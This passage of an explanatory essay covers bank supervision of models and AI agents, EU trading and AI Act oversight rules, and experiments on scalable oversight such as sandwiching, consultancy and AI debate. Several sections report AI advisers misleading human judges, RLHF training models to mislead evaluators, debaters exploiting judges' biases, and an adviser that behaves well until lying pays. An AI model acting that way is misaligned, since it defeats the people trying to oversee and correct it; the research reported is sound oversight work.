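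The agencies loosened much of the rest. They now expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they no longer expect banks to review every model at least once a year. They also said that examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, although examiners can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before anyone has validated it if the bank takes extra care, such as by limiting the model's use. JPMorgan's traders would presumably have claimed such a need in January 2012, when they were over their VaR limit.

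The new text also says that the quality of a review depends on its rigour and effectiveness, not on the reviewers' position in the organisation. This is reasonable, since a separate department that only fills in forms adds nothing. But an outsider can see from an organisation chart whether the reviewers work for the people who built the model, while judging a review's rigour takes some of the expertise that the outsider lacks.

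The agencies also narrowed their definition of a model to exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Knight's router would probably fall outside the definition, so even a bank that followed the guidance closely might never subject such a program to effective challenge.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. The agencies called them "novel and rapidly evolving" and told banks to rely on their existing risk management. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that this left bankers to sort out the hardest cases themselves. The exclusion is understandable, because SR 11-7 suited models that behave the same way from one review to the next, but it left banks with the least specific guidance for the systems that are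 hardest to predict.

### The promised request and the November framework

To fill the gap, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised that the three agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future", particularly about banks' use of generative AI and AI agents. They do not appear to have published it by early December 2026. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC did make a separate, narrower request for comments on how it examines banks' information technology, including their response to AI threats.

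Even so, by June examiners were asking whether banks had "kill switches" and human oversight for their AI systems (CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). By October they were asking how banks limit AI agents, approve and trace their actions, and shut them down (Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026).

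On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for its examiners on AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new term. The framework covers banks' market activities along with lending, payments and customer service, so it is the closest thing to a current statement on AI trading from a US bank supervisor. It creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

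The framework ties the strength of controls to what could go wrong. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-following agent with permission to start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Knight's router, a simple program with direct access to the market, illustrates this risk.

National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* describes the OCC's expectations of human reviewers, who may need expertise, information, capacity and the authority to reject, change or halt an action. Capacity and information are useful additions to the older idea of effective challenge, because an expert with full authority can still fail if 500 approvals arrive in an hour. The OCC recognises that oversight can be undermined by high volumes and by monitoring that leaves a person too little time to step in. For AI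 agents, it also suggests limits on permissions and on the rate of actions, along with circuit breakers and kill switches, which are the kinds of control that would have helped Knight.

One of the OCC's suggestions would let examiners find a problem without judging the AI system's reasoning. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that a bank may write down what a system is allowed to do, in testable terms. Examiners may then treat anything outside those bounds as a control failure, even if the action looks reasonable. For example, if an agent may trade only government bonds but buys shares, nobody needs to decide whether the shares were a good purchase.

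Reviewing a system once, before its first use, may not be enough. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that an AI system can give different answers to the same question, and that its behaviour can change when a vendor updates it. Later changes can also alter how ordinary software behaves, as when Knight's programmers disabled Power Peg's counter by changing another part of the router.

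European supervisors have worried more openly about AI in markets. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely. A limit on order size might not catch this, because each order could be small and deliberate.

### Europe's trading standard

The EU has detailed rules for firms that trade by algorithm, whether or not the algorithm uses AI. Regulatory Technical Standard 6 (RTS 6), which has applied since January 2018, assigns much of the monitoring to the firm's own staff. The trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function must both monitor it in real time. Alerts must reach them within five seconds of the triggering event.

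RTS 6 requires a firm to have enough staff with technical knowledge of its systems and strategies. Compliance staff need only a general understanding of how the algorithms work, but they must stay in contact with colleagues who know them in detail. They must also have access to the kill function, which cancels all of the firm's outstanding orders at once, or be able to reach someone who does. A compliance officer who suspects a fault can therefore get trading stopped without first working out the cause.

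Firms must also have controls that act automatically. One counts how many times an algorithm has repeated a strategy and disables the system after a set number of repetitions. The system stays off until a designated person switches it back on. This control might have stopped Power Peg within seconds, depending on the limit Knight had set. The rule's requirement to test algorithms before use would have helped less, because Knight's new code worked and the technician made the mistake afterwards.

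The firm sets most of these thresholds itself and assesses its own compliance every year, which makes sense to the extent that it knows its algorithms best. But Knight also assessed itself, and its staff sincerely concluded that its controls were adequate.

### A legal duty to make understanding possible

The EU's AI Act goes further in requiring that overseers be able to understand the system. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remember that people tend to trust computers too much. They must also be able to disregard the output or stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence,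 training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys. The list includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or sets prices for life and health insurance, but not AI used for trading, so a bank's trading algorithm will normally fall under RTS 6 rather than Article 14.

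### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, doubts that rules like Article 14 can work. In a 2022 article he surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. They often defer to an algorithm when it is wrong, or overrule it when it is right. A human overseer may make things worse by creating false confidence in a bad system and taking the blame when it fails.

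*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) cites Green's argument and adds another reason for doubt, that overseers may not control which cases reach them. Yorke used an AI model in eight reasonable setups to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 topics. All eight were about equally accurate, at 68 to 70 percent. Yorke then applied the same rule to each, flagging an answer for human review if its score, a rough measure of the model's confidence, was below 0.99. The rule flagged 0.9 percent of the answers under one setup and 41 percent under another.

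Comparing the setups with each other would not have solved the problem, because on 191 questions, about 16 percent of the total, all eight gave the same answer and the human coders had given a different one. The experiment shows that even an excellent reviewer might see hardly any of the errors. It cannot show how well people would have caught them, because no reviewers took part and the human coders may sometimes have been wrong.

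Defenders of Article 14 can reply that the Act obliges providers to make their systems understandable and users to appoint competent overseers, rather than simply assuming that people can oversee the systems. It also sets separate requirements for accuracy and testing. Defenders can also point out that much of Green's evidence concerns people judging an algorithm's advice case by case. Stopping a system that is plainly going wrong is easier, and the Act requires a way to do it.

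This reply is fairly convincing about stopping a system, but less convincing about understanding it. An overseer can have good documentation and training and still not understand the system, and experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth suggest that the overseer may not notice. Even with a stop button, someone has to decide to press it. Knight's senior staff saw the positions growing from the open, but the trading went on for 45 minutes.

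Green wants a government agency to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. He does not conclude that governments should simply remove people from the process. A trading firm could gather evidence about its own oversight by planting faults in a simulated market and timing how long its staff take to stop the system. For slower work, it could use comprehension audits, which test whether people understand what they have approved.

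## Laypeople checking one AI adviser

Official inquiries can only reconstruct what overseers believed, usually after a disaster. Experimenters can instead choose questions whose answers they know and record how confident people are before and after hearing advice. Some do this to study scalable oversight, the problem of how to supervise AI systems that surpass people at the task being judged.

In the basic experiment, laypeople answer questions beyond their knowledge and can first question an AI adviser that is usually right. Someone who accepts everything the adviser says will match its score. To beat that score, they must reject some of its wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design of this kind in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between the laypeople's and the experts'. The experts take part only at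 the end, when they mark the answers. The aim is to find methods that would still work if there were no experts to ask.

### The hopeful result of 2022

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment with ten people and a chatbot built by the AI company Anthropic. Five people answered exam questions on school, university and professional subjects. The other five answered questions about short stories that normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, with five minutes for each question. Everyone answered 100 questions with the chatbot and 100 others without it.

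| Task | People alone | Chatbot alone, at its best | People with the chatbot | Experts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% | 90% |
| Timed stories | 49% | 67% | 77% | 94% |

On both tasks, people working with the chatbot beat the chatbot alone by about ten points. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic. Some cleared its memory and asked again to see whether the answer changed. For the stories, they asked it for a quotation and searched the text for the passage. This kind of existence check showed whether the passage was real without requiring anyone to read the whole story.

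The chatbot also made people more confident. On exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54 to 80 percent, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. When the group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent, it was right only 81 percent of the time.

Bowman and colleagues excluded the best participant on each task. These two had scored 84 and 89 percent without help, better than the chatbot, so they did not fit a design meant for people who know less than the AI. But this removed the people the chatbot was least likely to help. The experimenters also revealed the right answer after every question, which few real overseers can count on.

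### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the 2022 data and suggested a less impressive explanation for the exam results, which is that people answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. People who got a question right had sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages about it, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. The gap was wider in a repeat of the experiment, at 3.6 messages to 5.8. If people had succeeded mainly by cross-examining the chatbot, one might expect those who answered correctly to have sent more messages.

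Suppose a person faces 100 questions with four options each, knows 40 of the answers and guesses the rest, getting about 40 + 60 ÷ 4 = 55 right. A model gets 70 percent right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the remaining 60, they will get 40 + 42 = 82 right. That is higher than the person's 55 and the model's 70, although the person caught none of the model's errors on the 60 questions they could not answer.

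Now suppose a better model also knows all 40 of those answers but does no better on the other 60.

| Model | Person alone | Model alone | Person answers what they know and defers on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses some of what the person knows | 55 | 70 | 82 |
| Knows everything the person knows | 55 | 82 | 82 |

The person no longer adds anything, because

gain over the model = share of questions the person knows × share of those that the model gets wrong

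The rule also requires people to recognize which answers they know. If 4 of the person's 40 answers are wrong, the combined score falls to 78, and the person would score higher by copying the second model every time.

The message counts are fairly weak evidence that people followed this rule, since they may have asked more about harder questions. On the story questions, the number of messages was not significantly linked to accuracy. But people seem to defer more when they are unsure. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 27 participants whose first answers sometimes differed from an AI's. They switched to the AI's answer 82 percent of the time when they were least confident and 36 percent when they were most confident.

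### Study 1: an adviser that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that participants probably couldn't answer from their own knowledge. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions, each with two possible answers. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The adviser was GPT-3.5, which had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

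Participants knew the adviser was usually but not always right. They also received tips from the 2022 experiment, such as resetting the conversation to cross-examine the model. They could not search the internet and typically spent about seven minutes on each question.

Their accuracy rose from 55 percent before the conversation to 71 percent after it. Accepting the model's original answer every time would have scored 75 percent. Participants were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, which implies that they were right on about 82 percent of those it had got right. Their final score therefore breaks down as

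final accuracy = model's accuracy + wrong answers corrected − right answers rejected

or about 75 − 13 + 9 = 71 percent. They did correct some errors, but they lost more by rejecting good advice. If the model had been right 95 percent of the time and people had corrected and rejected its answers at the same rates, they would have scored only 80 percent. People would probably trust a better model more, but the example shows why checking can become more costly as an adviser improves.

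The researchers read all 72 conversations in which people overcame a wrong answer. In 20 of them, the model had given the right answer this time. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the right answer from its replies, or both. The other 12 included slips, one case of prior knowledge and several cases in which the person had learned nothing useful. So questioning the model exposed or corrected its error in about a fifth of the 192 cases. That share might be lower with a model that makes consistent mistakes or deceives people competently.

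Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. They scored 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others, but the planned tests found no significant overall benefit. On the questions the model had got wrong, people who had read both arguments did clearly better, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Reading the arguments made people generally less inclined to follow the model. This helped them when it was wrong, but their probability estimates were less accurate overall, probably because they were doubting an adviser that was usually right.

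### Study 2: twenty minutes of online research

A supervisor or auditor can usually consult sources other than the person they are checking. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already completed a small version of the task, and let them search the internet. Each freelancer worked through 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. The topics were again law, surgery and Lojban.

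For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75 percent of the time, and estimated again. Researchers call this setup open consultancy, because the adviser argues for the answer it prefers. Finally, participants spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using other AI systems, and gave their final estimates. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they look into.

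| What participants had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| The same, plus GPT-4's suggested questions | 73% |
| Online research only (a separate group of 10 people) | 73% |

Accepting GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75 percent, so 48 sessions of research left the average participant no better off. On average, research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. The last 39 participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer, but they also became more confident in wrong answers.

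One of the Lojban questions suggests how this can happen. It asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed in only one word. GPT-4 explained the whole sentence, including the opening words, which both options shared. Someone who looked up those words and confirmed GPT-4's translation of them would have learned nothing about which option was right, but might still have felt more confident in its answer. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and a person who checks them one by one may keep finding reasons to believe it.

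Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. This is plausible, but the study does not show that seeing GPT-4's answer made people less accurate. The ten people who never saw it did about as well, although that group was small and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random. Scores within the group also varied widely: two people scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while another two scored 50 and 58 percent.

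The suggested research questions did not help. Among the first 67 participants, those who received them scored 72 percent, compared with 74 percent for those who did not. Experts judged that only about 40 percent of the suggestions were likely to lead a layperson in a useful direction. An overseer who lets a strategy's author decide what to investigate may also be led in unhelpful directions, even if the author is trying to help.

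### Newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now very old, but experiments of this kind with the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) used GPT-5-mini, which is newer than GPT-4 but well behind those leading models. More than 420 laypeople answered questions that tested knowledge, fact-finding, reading and detecting deception. The majority vote of the people who answered each question was right 50 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the AI.

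The researchers then combined the two sets of answers, using the people's answer when the AI was unsure. This raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them could not have raised accuracy by more than that. The AI's confidence was also a poor predictor of which questions those were.

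Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the AI was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28 to 38 percent, about the same as the AI's own accuracy. Their accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the AI had got right, but by only 5 points on those it had got wrong, and the 5-point rise may have been due to chance.

In another test, the AI split each question into smaller ones and passed the hardest parts to people. This helped with some reading and fact-finding tasks but not with detecting deception. When people had to judge whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, the smaller questions were about the conversation's topic, such as gardening, so nobody was looking for deception. Similarly, the SEC's examiners looked for front-running by Madoff and did not check whether his trades existed.

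Better displays do not necessarily help either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the adviser was right 75 percent of the time, and the experimenters varied how much of its evidence people saw. With one display, people followed 77 percent of the right advice, up from 68 percent with another, but they rejected only 35 percent of the wrong advice, down from 44 percent, so they trusted the adviser more without getting better at telling when it was right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams, suggests one reason. An explanation that showed the AI understood the question was a good sign that its answer was right, but people relied more on superficial features, such as quotations.

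An overseer may do better seeing an AI's evidence without its conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on it too much when it showed its conclusion, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

### Learning whether the adviser was right

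People might learn to distrust a bad adviser, but this seems to depend on someone telling them the right answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five reasoning questions with an AI. Unlike the advisers in Recchia and colleagues' studies, this one argued for whichever answer the experimenters assigned. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time with some students and the wrong answer every time with others. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often students then adopted its answer.

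| Fifth question | Did students learn the right answers as they went? | After four right answers from the AI | After four wrong answers from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student had answered correctly and confidently | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student had answered correctly and confidently | No | 38% | 48% |

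Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference. With feedback, students became much warier of an AI that had been wrong, but a good record also made them easier to mislead. After seeing the AI confirmed right four times, two-thirds of students gave up a correct answer they had been about 95 percent sure of. An honest track record is useful evidence about an adviser that is trying to be right, but much less useful if the adviser's aims can change from one question to the next. Students who realised that the AI was often wrong could not tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

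An overseer who cannot judge an answer can decline to approve it, as some firms did when LTCM would not explain its strategies. AI advice may make people less willing to do this. In five experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to AI advice almost stopped saying this. They also became more confident, even though the advice was usually wrong and made them less accurate. Rewarding accuracy only partly restored their willingness to admit ignorance.

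Training methods can also make an AI system's advice harder to check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training a model on human approval raised evaluators' error rates.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes dividing the work among specialists who each know only one field, instead of having one person judge the whole answer. For example, a heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can still rule out heart disease.

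Suppose an AI must choose between four diseases for each patient, and each disease belongs to a different specialist. For every case, the overseer picks one specialist at random and asks whether the disease is in their field. If the specialist says yes, the overseer has the right answer. If the specialist says no, the overseer has ruled out one of the three wrong answers and can check whether the AI chose it. When the AI is wrong, there is a one in three chance that it chose the answer the specialist ruled out. So, among the cases where the specialist said no,

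AI's error rate = (number of options − 1) × share of cases in which the AI chose the ruled-out answer

If the AI chose the ruled-out answer in 30 cases out of 300, its error rate is about 3 × 10 = 30 percent, so its accuracy is about 70 percent. The overseer has measured this without anyone diagnosing the patients.

Each rejection carries less information than a right answer, so the overseer needs more of them. To get an equally precise estimate,

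rejections needed per right answer = 1 + (number of options − 2) ÷ AI's accuracy

In the example this is 1 + 2 ÷ 0.7, or about 3.9.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on benchmarks, using the answer keys to simulate the specialists. On a set of medical exam questions, the AI's accuracy according to the full answer key was 92.7 percent, and the estimate from 300 simulated rejections, averaged over three runs, was the same. On a broader set of questions, the average estimate was 77 percent and the actual accuracy was 78, but the standard deviation across runs was more than 12 points. The method worked least well when the AI had to assign Japanese financial reports to one of 16 industries, because there were many options and the AI was usually wrong. Combining rejections with some right answers made the estimates vary less. The researchers also used rejections to guide an automated search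 for better ways to organise AI agents, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

Real specialists would make mistakes that the simulated ones did not. If 2 percent of the rejections in the example ruled out the right answer, the estimated accuracy would fall from 70 to about 66 percent. The method estimates how often the AI is wrong but does not identify most of the errors, so it is better suited to deciding whether to use an AI system than to approving a particular answer.

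It also works best when each possible answer falls within one specialist's field. Yin and colleagues suggest that engineers looking for a bug could each rule out their own part of a product. But specialists who each check one part can miss a danger that comes from how the parts work together, as it did at LTCM.

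## Laypeople judging a debate between AI advisers

A layperson questioning a single adviser may not know where to look for a flaw. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, each looking for flaws in the other's case, and a human judge chooses between them. A judge who could not have found a flaw alone may still recognise it when the opponent points it out. The SEC's examiners had no such opponent present when they questioned Madoff.

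### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

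The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, an AI system trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth. Irving and his colleagues wrote that only experiments could show whether the assumption holds in a particular setting.

A debate can be short even when the subject is large, because the debaters only need to discuss the point where they disagree. Suppose one adviser claims that 1,024 invoices add up to $5 million, and the other says the total is false. The first adviser must give a subtotal for each half of the invoices, and the judge checks that the two subtotals add up to $5 million. If they do and the total is false, at least one subtotal must be false. The opponent picks a half with a false subtotal, the first adviser splits it again, and they continue until one invoice is left.

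rounds needed = log₂(number of invoices)

This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 invoices and 20 for about a million. The judge only adds pairs of numbers and looks at one invoice. But Irving and colleagues stress that debate works only if the debaters cannot fake the evidence they reveal, so the judge still needs something like an existence check on the invoice.

They also warned that judges may keep their earlier beliefs regardless of the debate, or lose track of a long one. Some conclusions depend on weighing many weak pieces of evidence, and a debate that narrows to a single point may do this badly.

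### The first experiments with people

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, most of them experienced debaters, to argue and judge questions about science fiction stories. In each debate, only the debaters had read the story. They could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

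The experiment compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears one adviser argue for one answer. The experimenters chose that answer at random, so the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent after consultancies. They were fairly well calibrated after debates but overconfident when they felt most certain. In almost half of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

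Results with AI debaters soon improved. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also used stories that only the advisers could read. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60 percent without help, according to the survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). In tests with AI judges, more persuasive advisers made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. This suggested that debate might become more useful as AI systems improve.

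### COVID-19 claims and opposing beliefs

An overseer often already has an opinion about a strategy, whereas judges rarely have one about a story they have not read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) therefore chose a subject on which people already disagreed, COVID-19. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views and half who believed that the virus was man-made and doubted vaccines or masks. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure. In each session they spent about 11 minutes questioning either two opposing GPT-4o advisers or a single one. The single adviser again argued for the wrong answer about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

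| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

Both groups were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but the gap of about five points among sceptics could be due to chance.

The researchers measured the judges' calibration with the Brier score, for which lower is better:

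Brier score = average of (stated confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

Lower scores are better, and someone who always reports 50 percent confidence scores 0.25. Judges did only slightly better than that after debate, scoring 0.231, and did worse after hearing a single adviser in consultancy, scoring 0.335.

The comparison was not entirely fair. All 68 people did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their initial accuracy was only two points higher, but careful people may gain more from hearing two sides.

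### Corrected beliefs and unearned confidence

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned each of their 507 participants to one format. Of these, 92 judged the same question before and after reading a debate, and 80 questioned a single consultant. The others read debates and then answered a related question or discussed the case with other judges.

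Each person chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development. One choice was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only paid for research and concluded that such flights were not viable. The correct answer was that it had banned them. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued both sides of every debate.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
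|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 41% | 51% |
| Right afterwards | 58% | 49% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

Consultancy raised confidence the most and left people slightly less accurate. Debate corrected almost five times as many beliefs as it spoiled. Its advantage over consultancy was that it spoiled fewer right beliefs. Of the people who started out right, 11 percent changed to the wrong answer after a debate and 44 percent after a consultancy. Of those who started out wrong, 35 percent changed to the right answer after a debate and 41 percent after a consultancy. In the COVID-19 study, too, debate was not significantly better at correcting wrong answers, but fewer people abandoned right ones. So an opponent may be most useful for stopping a persuasive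 adviser from talking an overseer out of a correct judgment.

The groups were small enough that the final nine-point gap between them could easily be luck. The debate group also happened to start below the 50 percent expected from guessing, which left more beliefs to correct. The improvement within the debate group was statistically significant, however.

People who were more confident after reading a debate were more often right. Carro and colleagues pooled these judges with those who read a debate before a group discussion. In the whole pool, 61 percent were right, but among those who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75 percent were. The researchers also sorted judges of the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes, giving more weight to confident judges. The groups' accuracy rose from 46 to 65 percent. Discussing a debate after reading it did not help.

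AI judges would be much cheaper than people, but debates improved their accuracy less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent after debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, which may have been chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 percent. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the larger models already knew most of the answers. Rahman and colleagues got a better result with GPT-4o judges told to adopt the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants. After debates, these judges were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for people. An overseer who wanted to use an AI judge would have to test that particular model first.

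### Debaters who exploit judges' biases

The other study from October 2026 is much less favourable to debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about who committed the crime in a short detective story, which they had not read. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one debater used a rhetorical tactic meant to exploit a common bias, such as the tendency to find longer arguments more convincing. The debater accusing the real culprit used each tactic in half of the debates where it appeared, and the other debater used it in the rest.

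On average, the tactics moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. All four seemed to have similar effects, but the study was too small to confirm the effect of any one tactic. The 88 judges who correctly identified which side had used a tactic chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the rest. But they were no better than the rest at finding the culprit.

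The judges' confidence did not predict their accuracy. Those who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Self-reported expertise did not improve accuracy either. People who said they knew detective stories and puzzles well were right 42 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for those who said they did not. Neither experience of judging debates nor familiarity with the particular bias helped.

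Even when neither side used a tactic, judges were right only about 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. They found the culprit 75 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 32 percent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each of the four stories, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

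The test was severe. The researchers picked the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had most often thought guilty, and kept only the manipulated debates in which the tactic had swayed at least one of six AI judges. More importantly, they rewrote the speeches of the side using the tactic but left its opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never had a chance to point out the tactic, which is how debate is supposed to protect judges.

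### Why the results differ

The subject of the debates probably explains much of the difference. A debater who argues that the United States never restricted an existing supersonic market has to deny that Concorde was flying, and an opponent can point out that it was. In the detective debates, the researchers told both sides to stick to the facts of the story, and the side arguing for the wrong suspect could build its case entirely from true facts. The judge had to decide which suspect the evidence fitted better, and no single reply could settle that. Debate may therefore be better at exposing a fraud like Madoff's than a hidden risk like LTCM's, where every position was real and the question was how risky they were together.

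The experiments also differed in what judges could verify. Accuracy was highest, at 84 and 88 percent, in the experiments where the advisers had a text that settled the question. In the 2023 experiment, the judge also knew that the quotations were genuine. Accuracy was 70 percent in the COVID-19 debates, where judges could not open the sources the advisers cited and the researchers had supplied the false side with misinformation to cite. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show that verified quotations raised accuracy, but providing them would take little effort.

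The debaters' incentives were artificial in all three recent studies, because the researchers told the models which side to take and did not train them to win. A model trained to win might learn to expose tricks or to use them, and Carro and colleagues cite early evidence of both. In one experiment, training on debates made a model less likely to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. In another, training improved accuracy on mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the weaker AI judge.

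Finally, the studies used different comparisons. Liu and colleagues compared debates with and without tactics but had no group that heard only one adviser, so their results do not show that an overseer would be safer with one. A single adviser could use the same tactics with nobody to object.

The other two studies compared debate with an adviser that was wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues had designed this comparison as a deliberate worst case. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions, judges were right 84 percent of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37 percent when it argued for a falsehood. If people reacted the same way to an adviser with a different record, then

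judges' accuracy = 84% × share of cases where the adviser is right + 37% × share where it is wrong

| How often the adviser is right | Judges' accuracy with that adviser | Judges' accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 70% |

On these figures, people would do better with a single adviser than with a debate once the adviser was right more than about 70 percent of the time. This fits the results of Recchia and colleagues, who found that showing people arguments for both answers helped where the model had been wrong but gave no clear benefit overall. Debate is like insurance against an adviser that is mistaken or dishonest in the case at hand. It is most useful to an overseer who cannot trust the adviser's record, for instance because the adviser may behave well until a decision is important enough to lie about.

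### Strategies whose flaws show later

The judges in these experiments read for a few minutes and then chose between two short answers, one of which the experimenters knew to be right. They were never asked to approve a strategy. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard only because the topics were unfamiliar, and that they required no long chain of reasoning or planning.

Irving and colleagues suggested holding one debate per action for an AI system that takes a series of actions. With a trading book, the judge might then approve each purchase without ever judging the whole. An opponent could object that the purchases are dangerous in combination, but that is a prediction, and the judge would have no document, such as an invoice, to check it against. If the flood insurer's opponent warned of a flood, the insurer could truthfully point to ten profitable years.

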